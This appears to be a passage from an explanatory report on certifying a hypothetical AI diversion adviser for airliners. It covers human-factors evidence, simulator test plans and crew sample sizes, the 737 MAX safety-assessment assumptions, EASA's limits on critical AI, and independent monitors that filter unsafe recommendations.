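The manufacturer can partly fill this gap through the operational suitability data, which already include data for qualifying simulators. It could require the simulator to run the same version of the model as the aircraft, with the same data sources and delays, and to let the instructor withhold or change individual facts. A testable criterion would be that the simulator produces the same ranking, reasons and warnings as the aircraft's own software for every case in a fixed test set. EASA plans guidance, an implementation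 manual and workshops for the new rules through 2027. The industry could raise the question at the first information session, in Cologne on 15 December 2026.

### Proposals for competency-based training

Many airlines organise training around competencies, such as communication and decision-making, instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. These programmes are usually called competency-based training and assessment (CBTA) or evidence-based training (EBT). EBT uses data from operations and training to choose what pilots practise. Two papers from 2026 propose adding work with AI to these programmes. Neither includes a trial, so they offer ideas for exercises but no evidence that the exercises work.

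Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human–AI Teaming*, want instructors to treat confusion about an AI system as a condition they can observe and assess. Pilots would practise saying they are unsure, describing how the system's output differs from what they expected, and using a set method to challenge it. They also recommend scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer.

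Scenarios with no clear right answer would suit a diversion in which experienced captains disagree about the best airport, and an instructor could assess how well the crew discussed the choice. They are less useful for measuring whether crews recognise wrong advice, because the instructor can't count how often crews rejected it without knowing which advice was wrong. An airline that wants to assess both skills would need ambiguous scenarios and ones with a clear answer, and should score them separately.

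*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) uses documents and interviews to study Turkish Airlines. The AI systems it describes support flight dispatch, crew rosters, maintenance and safety analysis, so the findings concern ground operations more than the cockpit. Sarikaya and colleagues report that staff from different cultural backgrounds can interpret the same AI output differently, and that unclear accountability can discourage people from challenging it. They also call scenario-based training critical, but give no performance results from before and after it.

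Their list of competencies links four existing ones to behaviour with AI:

| Competency | Behaviour that Sarikaya and colleagues propose | A version that an examiner could score for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Recognises AI uncertainty and system drift | Notices that the weather data are too old before choosing an airport |
| Decision-making | Critically evaluates recommendations | Compares the top airport with a source outside the adviser |
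| Communication | Clearly expresses disagreement with the AI | Tells the other pilot which fact contradicts the ranking |
| Workload management | Balances monitoring and manual intervention | Gives one pilot the aircraft and the other the airport comparison |

The term "system drift" in the first row needs some care, because both papers describe AI that adapts or learns over time, and the adviser does neither. Its rankings can still get worse if conditions change, for example when an airport closes a runway for a year.

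## What human-factors evidence can support certification?

An applicant can offer a certification authority human-factors evidence ranging from display drawings to flight tests. For the diversion adviser, the most informative evidence is probably a simulator test in which crews don't know that one ranking will be wrong. Neither the older European guidance on cockpit equipment nor the current American guidance states how many crews such a test needs or how many must pass, so the applicant has to propose both numbers and persuade the authority to accept them.

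### Five methods of showing compliance

The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), lists five methods. The 2007 edition of AMC 25.1302, which appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also lists five. The two texts are very similar because the FAA wrote its circular to harmonise with the European guidance.

| Method | What the applicant provides | Possible use for the adviser | Main limit |
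|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system | Show that pilots select an airport with the same cursor as on an approved display | Two approved features may clash when they share a cockpit |
| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout or a design philosophy | Show that each runway's status appears beside the airport | Does not show whether crews notice the status |
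| Calculation or analysis | An assessment on paper, without participants | Work out whether both pilots can read the list from their seats | The authority may question the method or the data behind it |
| Evaluation | A report on people using a mock-up, simulator or aircraft | Compare two versions of the display | The equipment may differ from the final design |
| Test | A similar report, but on equipment that conforms to the design | Measure how many crews reject a closed runway | The result covers only the conditions in the test |

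EASA rewrote AMC 25.1302 in December 2023. Such amendments apply to applications submitted after they take effect, according to EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023). A manufacturer applying in Europe today should therefore use the new text.

Evaluations and tests differ mainly in their equipment and witnesses. A test requires equipment that officials have verified against the design, and the authority attends. An evaluation can use equipment that does not conform to the design, and the authority usually does not attend. Neither is defined by its sample size, so an evaluation with 60 crews could reveal more about the effects of wrong advice than a test with three. The authority can also agree in advance to give an evaluation "certification credit", meaning it will count towards showing compliance.

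Conformity for the adviser should cover the model and its data as well as the screen, as in a training simulator. Other parts of the simulator can be simpler because FAA guidance allows the applicant to match realism to the issue under test.

The manufacturer might also want to use published experiments as its analysis, but the FAA may ask it to justify applying those data to its project. The manufacturer would have trouble doing this with the error rates of students who supervised a simulated life-support system, although those studies could still help it choose which scenarios to test.

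### When does a design get more scrutiny?

Both authorities expect more rigorous evidence for designs that are novel, complex or closely integrated with other systems. The applicant assesses these three properties early and agrees with the authority on which parts of the cockpit need extra attention.

A feature counts as more novel if it uses technology that operates in a new way, needs new procedures, changes how crews interact with equipment, or changes their tasks. The diversion adviser meets at least the first and last of these criteria, since pilots judge its shortlist instead of building their own.

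Complexity is less straightforward because both authorities assess it from the crew's perspective. Their examples are the number of items on a display and a knob with several modes. A list of five airports looks simple by this standard, even if the model behind it has millions of parameters. If the manufacturer called the adviser simple for that reason, the model, its least predictable part, could get too little scrutiny. The technology's novelty is therefore the better argument for requiring a simulator test.

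Integration concerns how systems depend on each other in ways that affect the crew. The adviser depends on fuel, weather and runway data, and its ranking may conflict with another display. Both authorities want the applicant to describe what the crew should conclude and do in such a conflict, whether or not anything has failed. The applicant could write that crews should trust the airport notices over the ranking, then test whether they do.

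### SESAR's process for air traffic systems

For controllers' tools, Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* cites SESAR's human performance process as the counterpart to CS 25.1302. The SESAR process is for research and development, so completing it does not give a tool legal approval. A team describes the new way of working, identifies its effects on people, and studies and reduces the problems. The team then decides whether the evidence is good enough for the concept to move to the next stage of development.

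The cockpit guidance starts with the equipment and assumes a trained crew, whereas SESAR's process starts with the whole change, including roles, procedures, teamwork and the transition into service. For a tool that sequences arriving aircraft, the team would have to consider who explains the current sequence at a shift change, which an assessment limited to the display could miss. The provider can reuse the findings in the safety assessment that its competent authority reviews.

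### What each design stage can show

The choice of method also depends on how far the design has progressed.

| Stage | What it can show about the adviser | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Which facts crews need and where they can find them | How often crews look for them |
| Walkthrough | Which labels or steps pilots misunderstand | What pilots do under time pressure |
| Part-task study | Whether one display leads to better choices than another | Whether the advantage survives among all the other cockpit tasks |
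| Full simulation | Whether crews catch a wrong ranking while dealing with a fault | Whether they still would after years of good advice |
| Flight trial | Whether the display and data work in a real aircraft | How crews respond to errors too dangerous to stage |
| Shadow-mode trial | How often the model is wrong with real data | How crews respond to its advice |
| In-service monitoring | How crews' use of the adviser changes over time | How many errors went unnoticed, unless someone checks later |

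An analyst can use a task analysis to list likely errors before the manufacturer has built anything. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, describes a method for doing this. It covers errors of commission and omission by a qualified crew in normal and abnormal conditions. An analyst applying it to the adviser might predict that both pilots will assume the ranking includes runway closures. The prediction would still need checking with pilots.

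In a walkthrough, a pilot might explain each step of a diversion in front of a static mock-up. If she takes the label "suitable" to mean "has enough fuel", the designer can change it the same day. In a part-task study, pilots would then use the live display, perhaps without flying the aircraft. The FAA warns that such studies may become less useful for showing compliance as cockpit systems become more integrated.

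Flight tests provide the most realistic conditions but the least control over them. The FAA recommends using them mainly to confirm earlier results. Guidance on cockpit displays from the US Department of Transportation (2013) also calls for compliance tests with production-quality hardware in the aeroplane, supplemented by laboratory data. A test crew could check that the list is readable in sunlight and refreshes on time, but testers should not let the crew fly to a closed airport to measure when they notice the closure.

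In shadow mode, the adviser runs on live data but nobody in operations sees its output. The manufacturer could have it rank airports during thousands of ordinary flights and have experienced captains check the results. If none of 3,000 independent rankings put an unusable airport first, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 1,000. However, rankings from many flights near the same storm would not be independent, and the claim would apply only to conditions like those in the trial.

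### A test plan for the closed runway

Suppose the notices list the top-ranked airport's runway as closed but the adviser's data do not, and the manufacturer wants to know whether at least 90% of crews reject that airport before entering the route. The plan below is an illustration, and no authority has set or endorsed its numbers.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Crews | 92 two-pilot crews from several airlines, none involved in developing the adviser; half fly with it and half without it, assigned at random |
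| Training | Only the course in the planned syllabus, taught by ordinary instructors, three months before the test |
| Briefing | Pilots agree to a study of diversion planning and know that equipment may behave as it would in service, but not that a ranking will be wrong |
| Flights | One to three diversions with correct rankings, then one with the closed runway |
| Workload | A hydraulic fault, normal radio traffic and ten minutes to decide, for both groups |
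| Main measure | The crew identify the closure and choose another airport before entering the route |
| Other measures | Correct rankings rejected, pages opened, time taken, fuel left and workload ratings |
| Acceptance criterion | At most one of the 46 crews with the adviser misses the closure, and at most four reject the correct ranking on their first flight |
| Exclusions | Only runs that a simulator fault interrupts before the final ranking appears; a new crew replaces each one |
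| Assessors | Two specialists from outside the design team score the recordings separately; a third settles disagreements |

Choosing representative crews is difficult, and GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* reports that existing guidance lacks detailed selection criteria. The guide, dated December 2025 on the page of GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, sets out pilot categories and a step-by-step selection method. Test pilots can find technical problems quickly, but because they look for faults professionally, they may be unusually good at spotting a bad ranking.

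The crews also need the right amount of training. In slides on the equivalent helicopter guidance, EASA makes the applicant responsible for ensuring that unfamiliarity with the system does not bias the result. But an extra day of coaching would bias it in the other direction. The manufacturer should keep to the planned training course. If that leaves crews struggling with the controls, it should change the course for future pilots too.

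The group without the adviser receives the same weather, fuel figures and notices. If many of these crews also miss the closure, the notice may be hard to find for reasons unrelated to AI. If nearly all of them catch it but the crews with the adviser don't, the ranking is probably discouraging the crews who see it from checking.

Route entries and page logs need little interpretation, but assessors need more judgement to decide whether a crew recognised the closure or rejected the airport for another reason. They can score this from the pilots' conversation and chosen route, with the adviser's screen masked and references to it removed from the audio. They should not know which group a crew belonged to. The authority can attend but should not prompt the crew.

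EASA proposed recording such assessments systematically on video, but dropped the proposal from its 2023 revision after manufacturers and others raised concerns. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-07* (2023), an applicant without video must be able to show that its observers captured everything necessary. Applicants may add physiological measurements to support what observers saw. Video seems well worth having for the adviser, because the important moment may be a brief remark during a radio call.

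A manufacturer that repairs and retests a failed design should report every attempt. A design with a true catch rate of exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing this plan once, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once if it is tested three times unchanged. The manufacturer also must not decide how many crews to test after seeing the results. If it stopped after 29 crews with no misses but tested 17 more after a single miss, the chance of wrongly passing that design would rise from 5% to 7%.

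### How many crews are enough?

If 27 of 30 crews catch the error, the observed rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Even if the true rate were only 80%, 27 or more crews would catch the error about one time in eight. The result is therefore compatible with a good design, but also with one where crews miss a fifth of wrong rankings.

To show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs a result that would occur no more than 5% of the time if the true rate were 90%. If all *n* crews catch the error, that probability is

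0.9ⁿ

It is 5.2% for 28 crews and 4.7% for 29, so the test needs 29 crews and no misses. If the plan allows one miss, the probability becomes

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This falls from 5.2% with 45 crews to 4.8% with 46. Allowing two misses requires 61 crews.

These rules protect the public from a poor design, but they can also fail a good one:

| Rule | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 98% |
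|---|---|---|---|
| 29 crews, no misses | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 crews, at most one miss | 5% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 crews, at most two misses | 5% | 41% | 88% |

A manufacturer whose crews have a true detection rate of 95% for these errors would fail the 46-crew test about two times in three, so it needs either a larger test or a design that performs well above the minimum. At two crews a day, the 92 crews in the plan would occupy a simulator for 46 days. Raising the target from 90% to 99% would require 299 crews in the adviser group alone, with no misses.

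Comparing the groups precisely takes even more crews. Suppose 5% of crews would miss the closure with or without the adviser. The manufacturer would then need roughly 235 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the adviser raises the miss rate by no more than five percentage points. The planned comparison can detect a large increase in the miss rate but would often fail to detect a small one.

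### Why can't a few crews repeat the test?

Ten crews could supply 30 results by flying three wrong rankings each, but the results would not be independent. Suppose nine careful crews catch all three errors and one careless crew misses all three. The total is again 27 of 30, but the manufacturer has learned only that nine of ten crews were careful. The 95% interval for nine out of ten is from about 55% to nearly 100%.

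Results from the same crew are usually similar without being identical. A common approximation for the number of independent results is

total results ÷ (1 + (results per crew − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar one crew's results are to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ρ = 0.5, the 30 results provide as much information as 30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 independent results. The manufacturer can't know ρ before the test, but a small preliminary study could roughly estimate it.

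Repeating the test also changes the crews, just as a single silent failure changed the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. An average over several errors would describe neither a crew's first encounter with an error nor a later one, and the first may be the only one the crew has in service.

The plan therefore puts one wrong ranking at the end of each session and takes one main result from each crew. The manufacturer can add another flight to study a second error but should report that result separately. If the planned syllabus includes practice with wrong rankings, the test measures the first error after training, which is still the right measure provided every future crew will have the same practice.

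The same limit applies to different types of error. Showing a 90% catch rate separately for closed runways, missing airports and old weather reports would take three groups of 46, or 138 crews with the adviser. The manufacturer could instead divide 46 crews among the three types, but it could claim only an average catch rate for that mixture. Good results for the other two types might mask a poor result for missing airports.

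### Expert judgement or statistics?

Certification practice relies much more on expert judgement than on tests of this size. Both authorities leave the method to be agreed case by case. EASA wrote in the 2007 guidance that applicants and authorities must use "some judgment and experience" to decide which parts of it apply, and that showing compliance with human-factors requirements often takes a great deal of interpretation.

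Observing a small number of crews is statistically defensible when the goal is to find problems. If a confusing label misleads 30% of crews, there is a 94% chance that it will mislead at least one crew in a sample of eight. An experienced observer who sees this once can often work out why and suggest a repair, so there is little reason to pay to test another 40 crews first. Experts can also notice a danger that nobody thought to measure, such as a captain silencing an alert to read the ranking.

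In an earlier paper, Lanzi and colleagues give another reason for caution about numbers. They observe that traditional safety assessment grew out of methods for physical components, which break and lend themselves to statistical quality control. Human performance depends more on changing circumstances. A catch rate of 95% in one scenario is not a fixed property of the crew, as a failure rate might be for a valve.

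However, eight crews reveal little about less common problems. An error that 5% of crews make has only a 34% chance of appearing in a group of eight. Experts who watch eight successful diversions may feel confident, but their experience cannot replace evidence from cases they have not seen. They may also disagree. CATA, a group of certification authorities, noted in *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018) that interpretations of 25.1302 diverged even though the requirement and guidance were harmonised.

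The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 drew attention to assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. GAMA's (2023) review of the recommendations that followed includes flight-crew assumptions, response times and representative pilots among its twelve main topics. According to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, EASA issued a memorandum with a structured method for validating expected crew behaviour. Both documents support testing assumptions instead of relying on designers' confidence in them, though neither shows that every assumption needs a large sample.

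It makes sense to use small studies and expert judgement to find and fix problems, and to run a large test only for the few claims that need a number. For example, an expert's opinion that crews "manage the error well" is not enough to support a manufacturer's claim that they catch at least 90% of a dangerous type of wrong ranking. Testing 46 crews would be wasteful, though, if the manufacturer claims only that pilots can read the airport names.

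### Monitoring after approval

A simulator can't reproduce years of mostly correct advice, so the manufacturer also needs evidence from service. In EASA's *Concept Paper*, Objective SA-02 covers the data the applicant should record for the in-service checks under SA-03. Provision ORG-03 concerns the organisation's process for continuing to assess safety using operational data and incidents.

Useful records for the adviser would include the ranking, the model version and data at the time, the pages the crew opened, and the airport they chose. Specialists could later reconstruct each diversion with the full facts and look for wrong rankings. They should not rely only on pilots' reports, because crews can't report errors they never noticed.

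Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, propose several early indicators of trouble, including trends in how often people override the AI, how often human and AI decisions conflict, and unusual confidence signals. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data showing that these indicators predict accidents.

An override rate is ambiguous by itself. Suppose crews reject 12% of top-ranked airports in the first year and 4% in the third. The model may have improved, or crews may have stopped checking. If the reconstructed rankings are no better and crews open the notices half as often, it becomes more likely that crews have stopped checking. The manufacturer could set a threshold for review in advance, such as crews checking an outside source in fewer than 80% of diversions.

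Monitoring is too slow to replace the simulator test. If a hypothetical fleet made 2,000 diversions a year and its adviser ranked an unusable airport first in 1 of every 1,000, about two such errors would occur each year. Collecting 29 of them would take more than 14 years, and each uncaught error could endanger an aircraft.

### Which changes require a new test?

The manufacturer might argue that a new version of the adviser's model is similar to the old one because the screen looks the same. The unchanged screen is good evidence that pilots can still read the list, but poor evidence that they will catch the list's errors, which may now occur in different conditions.

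A new crew test is needed when a change could plausibly affect whether crews notice a wrong ranking. This includes changes to the errors, the information crews can use to check for them, and the crews' reasons to check. The divisions below apply this rule to the adviser, though no authority has adopted them.

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A corrected spelling mistake on the display | Design description |
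| A retrained model whose errors are fewer but of the same types | Repeat the model's test cases; have pilots review a sample of the remaining errors |
| A retrained model with a new type of dangerous error | New crew test for that error |
| Longer or more persuasive reasons beside each airport | New crew test, even if the ranking is unchanged |
| A shared weather source for the ranking and the weather page | New analysis of independent checks, then a crew test if any remain |
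| Use in a new region with different notices or radio procedures | New crew test with pilots who fly there |
| A shorter training course | New crew test after the shorter course |

Retraining is the hardest case because the kinds of errors can change without this showing in overall accuracy. Version 2 might make half as many mistakes as version 1, but crews could catch a smaller share of them if they are all plausible and version 1's were mostly absurd. The manufacturer should compare the two versions' wrong rankings individually before deciding that the old crew test still applies.

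Small updates can also add up. If each version only has to resemble the previous one, version 10 may be very different from the version that crews tested. The manufacturer should therefore compare every release with the last version crews tested. It can agree limits on the differences with the authority during the first certification, before it has a finished update to release.

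## How much can a safety assessment rely on people catching AI errors?

A safety assessment can rely on people to catch AI errors only as far as tests show that they do so in the conditions where those errors occur. Assuming in general that trained crews will notice a bad ranking from the diversion adviser is not enough. Two fatal accidents with conventional automation followed an assessment based on a similar assumption about pilots.

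### How a crew's response sets the severity

An applicant begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and grades the effect of each failure on the aircraft. The grade often depends on what the crew do. For example, when the adviser's top-ranked airport has a closed runway, the crew lose a few minutes if they notice early, but the effect could be catastrophic if they notice only on the approach, with no fuel left for another airport.

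The grade then determines how much protection the design needs. Under the European guidance on CS 25.1309, a major failure should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. An applicant who grades a hazardous failure as major therefore allows it to occur 100 times as often as the guidance permits.

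An applicant can account for the crew's response in the assessment by multiplying the failure rate by the crew's miss rate, or by using the response to justify a lower grade. Reviewers can more easily overlook the second method because it gives them no number to question.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

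MCAS moved the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail to lower the nose when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It was conventional automation, not AI. On both flights it followed its programmed rules but acted on a false reading from one sensor. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

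Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major. It based that classification on assumptions about pilots that it used for all its models and that FAA guidance allowed.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the problem and counter it with the normal controls | Both crews countered the first nose-down movement at least partly, while also dealing with several alerts |
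| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column after switching off the electric trim |
| Pilots immediately remove the extra force by re-trimming | The Lion Air crew did so more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few movements |
| Pilots follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither crew carried it out at the first movement; the Ethiopian crew later used its cutout switches, but the flight data suggest the switches were back on before the crash |

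Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the test did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and had pilots evaluate it again in a simulator, but kept the same grade.

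A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they used the cutout switches, restored power, saw the problem return and cut the power again. They worked through three checklists and landed safely. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

The comparison with the adviser is limited because the 737 MAX pilots had many alerts and little time, whereas a crew with a bad ranking may have no alert and an hour to think. But a manufacturer could make the same testing mistake by giving crews a wrong ranking on a quiet flight, although the adviser mostly goes wrong in storms, when the radio is busy and airports are closing.

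The NTSB criticised both Boeing's assessment and the FAA's guidance, which gave manufacturers no clear direction on multiple alerts. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that the agency have manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure and that it develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to show crews more clearly which action to take first.

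### What changed in the United States

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 after requiring design changes and new pilot training, including time in a simulator. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, does not act when they disagree, and activates only once each time the measured angle becomes too steep. The new design therefore depends much less on pilots recognising a false activation.

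The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the Act, the FAA had to require safety assessments for significant changes to large aeroplanes and make applicants consider realistic pilot response times. The Act also set a deadline after which new approvals would require an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted designs already in the approval process from the alerting requirement, including two versions of the 737 MAX, but required additional safety features on the MAX.

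In August 2024, the FAA revised 14 CFR 25.1309 and related rules, mainly to address hidden failures and dangerous failure combinations. The new guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, still lets applicants take credit for appropriate crew action. Neither text sets an acceptable miss rate for pilots, so the manufacturer of an AI adviser would still have to justify the rate it uses.

### What is a measured miss rate worth?

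Suppose the adviser ranks a dangerous airport first in one diversion in 1,000, and crews miss 10% of these errors. The share of diversions with an unnoticed error is

1/1,000 × 0.10 = 1/10,000

If the 10% comes from a test in which three of 30 crews missed the error, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26.5%, the upper end of the confidence interval. At that rate, an error would go unnoticed in about one in 3,800 diversions. A fleet with 2,000 diversions a year would then have one unnoticed error about every two years instead of every five.

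To compare these figures with the limits for failures, the manufacturer has to convert them to rates per flight hour. If one flight in 500 diverts and the average flight lasts two hours (both numbers are invented), there is one diversion per 1,000 flight hours.

| Errors that crews miss | Unnoticed errors | Compared with the hazardous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 million flight hours | At the limit |
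| 26.5% | 1 in 3.8 million | Nearly three times too frequent |
| 100% (no credit for crews) | 1 in 1 million | Ten times too frequent |

If an unnoticed error would be catastrophic, crews could miss no more than one in 1,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 crews and see no misses. Nobody is likely to run such a test, so the manufacturer would have to change the design to make the error rarer or less harmful.

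### Why multiplying can fail

Multiplying the two rates works only if the miss rate applies to the errors the adviser makes. That rate might not apply if, for example, most of the errors occur in storms, for which the adviser had little training data, and crews in storms are too busy to check much.

| | Ordinary weather | Storms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversions | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
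| Dangerous rankings | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Chance that a crew would miss one | 5% | 55% | 10% on average across diversions |
| Unnoticed errors | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

The adviser is still wrong in one diversion in 1,000. If the manufacturer tested crews in the mix of weather found across all diversions, it would measure a miss rate of about 10% and predict ten unnoticed errors per 100,000 diversions. The actual number is 50, or one in 2,000 diversions, because nine in ten errors occur in the weather where crews are worst at catching them.

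The 737 MAX accidents had a similar common cause, a faulty sensor that both activated MCAS and set off alerts that competed for the pilots' attention. For the adviser, it could be an outdated weather report that also feeds the crew's weather page.

If most of the adviser's errors are absurd, such as recommending airports far beyond the aircraft's range, crews will catch more than the average suggests. Without evidence about whether its errors tend to be easy or hard to catch, all 100 dangerous rankings could fall among the diversions where crews would miss them, so the cautious assumption is that crews catch none.

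The same problem arises when an assessment takes credit for a second pilot. If each pilot alone misses 30% of errors, both would miss 9% if their misses were independent. But they read the same list and often the same weather page. In Skitka's experiment with students, adding a second observer made no significant difference.

### Can anyone predict crew errors?

EASA considers the probabilities of flight-crew error impossible to predict, and a joint study by the FAA and industry reached a similar conclusion in 2002. According to the NTSB, the study found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and found the qualitative methods not very satisfactory either. By 2019, the NTSB thought that more rigorous, validated methods for assessing pilots' responses to failures probably existed, but was concerned that certification did not require them.

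Other industries estimate the probability of human error. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s, starts with a basic error probability for a type of task and increases it for conditions such as time pressure. EUROCONTROL supported an adaptation of HEART for air traffic controllers, called CARA.

HEART gives a complex task that demands a high level of comprehension and skill a basic error probability of 16%. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. An analyst who judges that 20% of the full effect applies to a crew checking the adviser's ranking would calculate

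0.16 × ((11 − 1) × 0.20 + 1) = 0.48

A colleague might call the check a fairly simple task done in a hurry, which has a starting miss rate of 9%, and apply only 10% of the time effect, which doubles that rate (0.09 × 2 = 0.18). For the same crew, the estimated miss rate is therefore 48% or 18%, depending on these two judgements.

Such estimates are more useful for comparing designs than for showing that a design meets a limit. For example, they could suggest that giving crews more time would help more than rewording a label. A simulator test gives better evidence of the actual miss rate.

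EASA's scepticism about numbers seems justified, but an assessment without them is not necessarily cautious. Boeing graded the MCAS failure as major by assuming that pilots would respond in time, which did not require a miss rate. A manufacturer can check such an assumption by asking whether the grade would change if a quarter or half of crews missed the error. If it would, the assumption needs strong evidence, even if the assessment contains no probability.

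### EASA's limit on critical AI

EASA's concept paper excludes assurance levels A and B, which keeps the adviser's AI part out of functions whose errors could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. EASA calls this a precaution based on current knowledge and intends to revisit it as experience with machine learning grows.

However, the limit depends on the severity grade, which can depend on assumptions about the crew. The manufacturer could place the adviser at level C by assuming that crews will catch any dangerous ranking. If that assumption is wrong, the adviser belongs at a level that EASA does not accept. The limit therefore protects passengers only if the authority examines the evidence for that assumption.

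The concept paper also has two objectives on safety risk mitigation. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the evidence on how the model learned and how far people can explain it is enough, or an extra layer of protection is needed. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides that layer if one is needed. EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and switching to a traditional backup when it is unacceptable. Letting users switch the AI function off may also be appropriate.

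These measures address remaining uncertainty about the model. The applicant cannot use them in place of a safety assessment. A switch protects a crew only if they realise they should use it, which was part of the problem with the cutout switches on the 737 MAX.

NPA 2025-07 appears to keep a limit on criticality. In Halldale's article on the proposal, EASA describes "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" as one of its deliberate boundaries, but does not say whether the excluded levels match those in the concept paper. Until EASA adopts final rules, a manufacturer would be unwise to plan an adviser above level C.

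EASA's 2026 conference paper warns more directly that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, it proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This proposal does not cover cockpit equipment, but by its standard, a captain's glance at a weather page fed by the same data would not count as verification.

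### Pilots, EASA and developers

Pilots' organisations want people to keep the final say. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), its joint position with the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, calls for AI to present options to pilots, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. Under this position, pilots should choose which option to take, if any, start the action themselves and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

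The invented adviser meets most of these demands, since it offers several airports and leaves the choice to the crew. But a crew with the authority to reject a ranking may still not notice an error in it. ECA and IFALPA recognise this danger and warn that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. Their argument is a good reason to leave the decision to the captain, but it does not justify assuming a low miss rate in the safety assessment.

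Their second reason for limiting AI's authority is that when a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may then act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best outcome. In Halldale's article, ECA cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA allows for shared decisions at Level 2, so the disagreement is mainly about more automated systems than the diversion adviser.

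The two organisations also reject "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace. Taken strictly, this would exclude many trained models. In an ETH Zürich master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) explains that neural networks often use millions of unstructured intermediate calculations. This generally makes it hard or impossible to verify whether a network has captured a known mechanism, such as how water on a runway affects braking.

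EASA agrees with the pilots that AI must not lower safety standards, but it accepts new kinds of evidence for meeting them. The pilots' objection is strongest where, even with that evidence, nobody can explain why an AI adviser failed. The pilots also demand that investigators be able to reconstruct what an AI system showed its user. This seems achievable even for an opaque model, since a recorder can store the ranking and its inputs.

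EASA reports that safety requirements are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit rules that engineers can inspect more easily. In Halldale's article, the simulator and training company CAE supports assessing conventional failures together with AI-specific hazards, and repeating the assessment as new hazards emerge. This approach suits a learned system whose errors are only partly known at approval, but it doesn't settle how much credit crews should get for catching errors when the system enters service.

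### Technical alternatives to human detection

A manufacturer can reduce its reliance on crews by stopping some wrong advice before it reaches them.

| Alternative | For the diversion adviser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | A conventional program removes airports that break fixed rules on runway length, crosswind or fuel | Misses dangers that the rules or its data leave out |
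| Restricted use | The adviser works only in cruise, with at least 30 minutes to decide | Crews lose its help in the most urgent cases |
| Withheld advice outside the ODD | No ranking appears when weather reports are too old | The system must recognise that it is outside the ODD |
| Conventional backup | An unranked list shows runways, weather and fuel for each airport | Something must prompt the crew to use it |

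The independent monitor is the most promising option because it can make the worst outcome less severe, even if crews miss every error the adviser makes. If a separate program with its own runway data removes every closed or unsuitable runway, the adviser can still recommend a poor airport, but not one without an open, suitable runway. Engineers can write the monitor's rules as ordinary software and check them by established methods. The monitor would have to be outside the AI part to support a lower assurance level.

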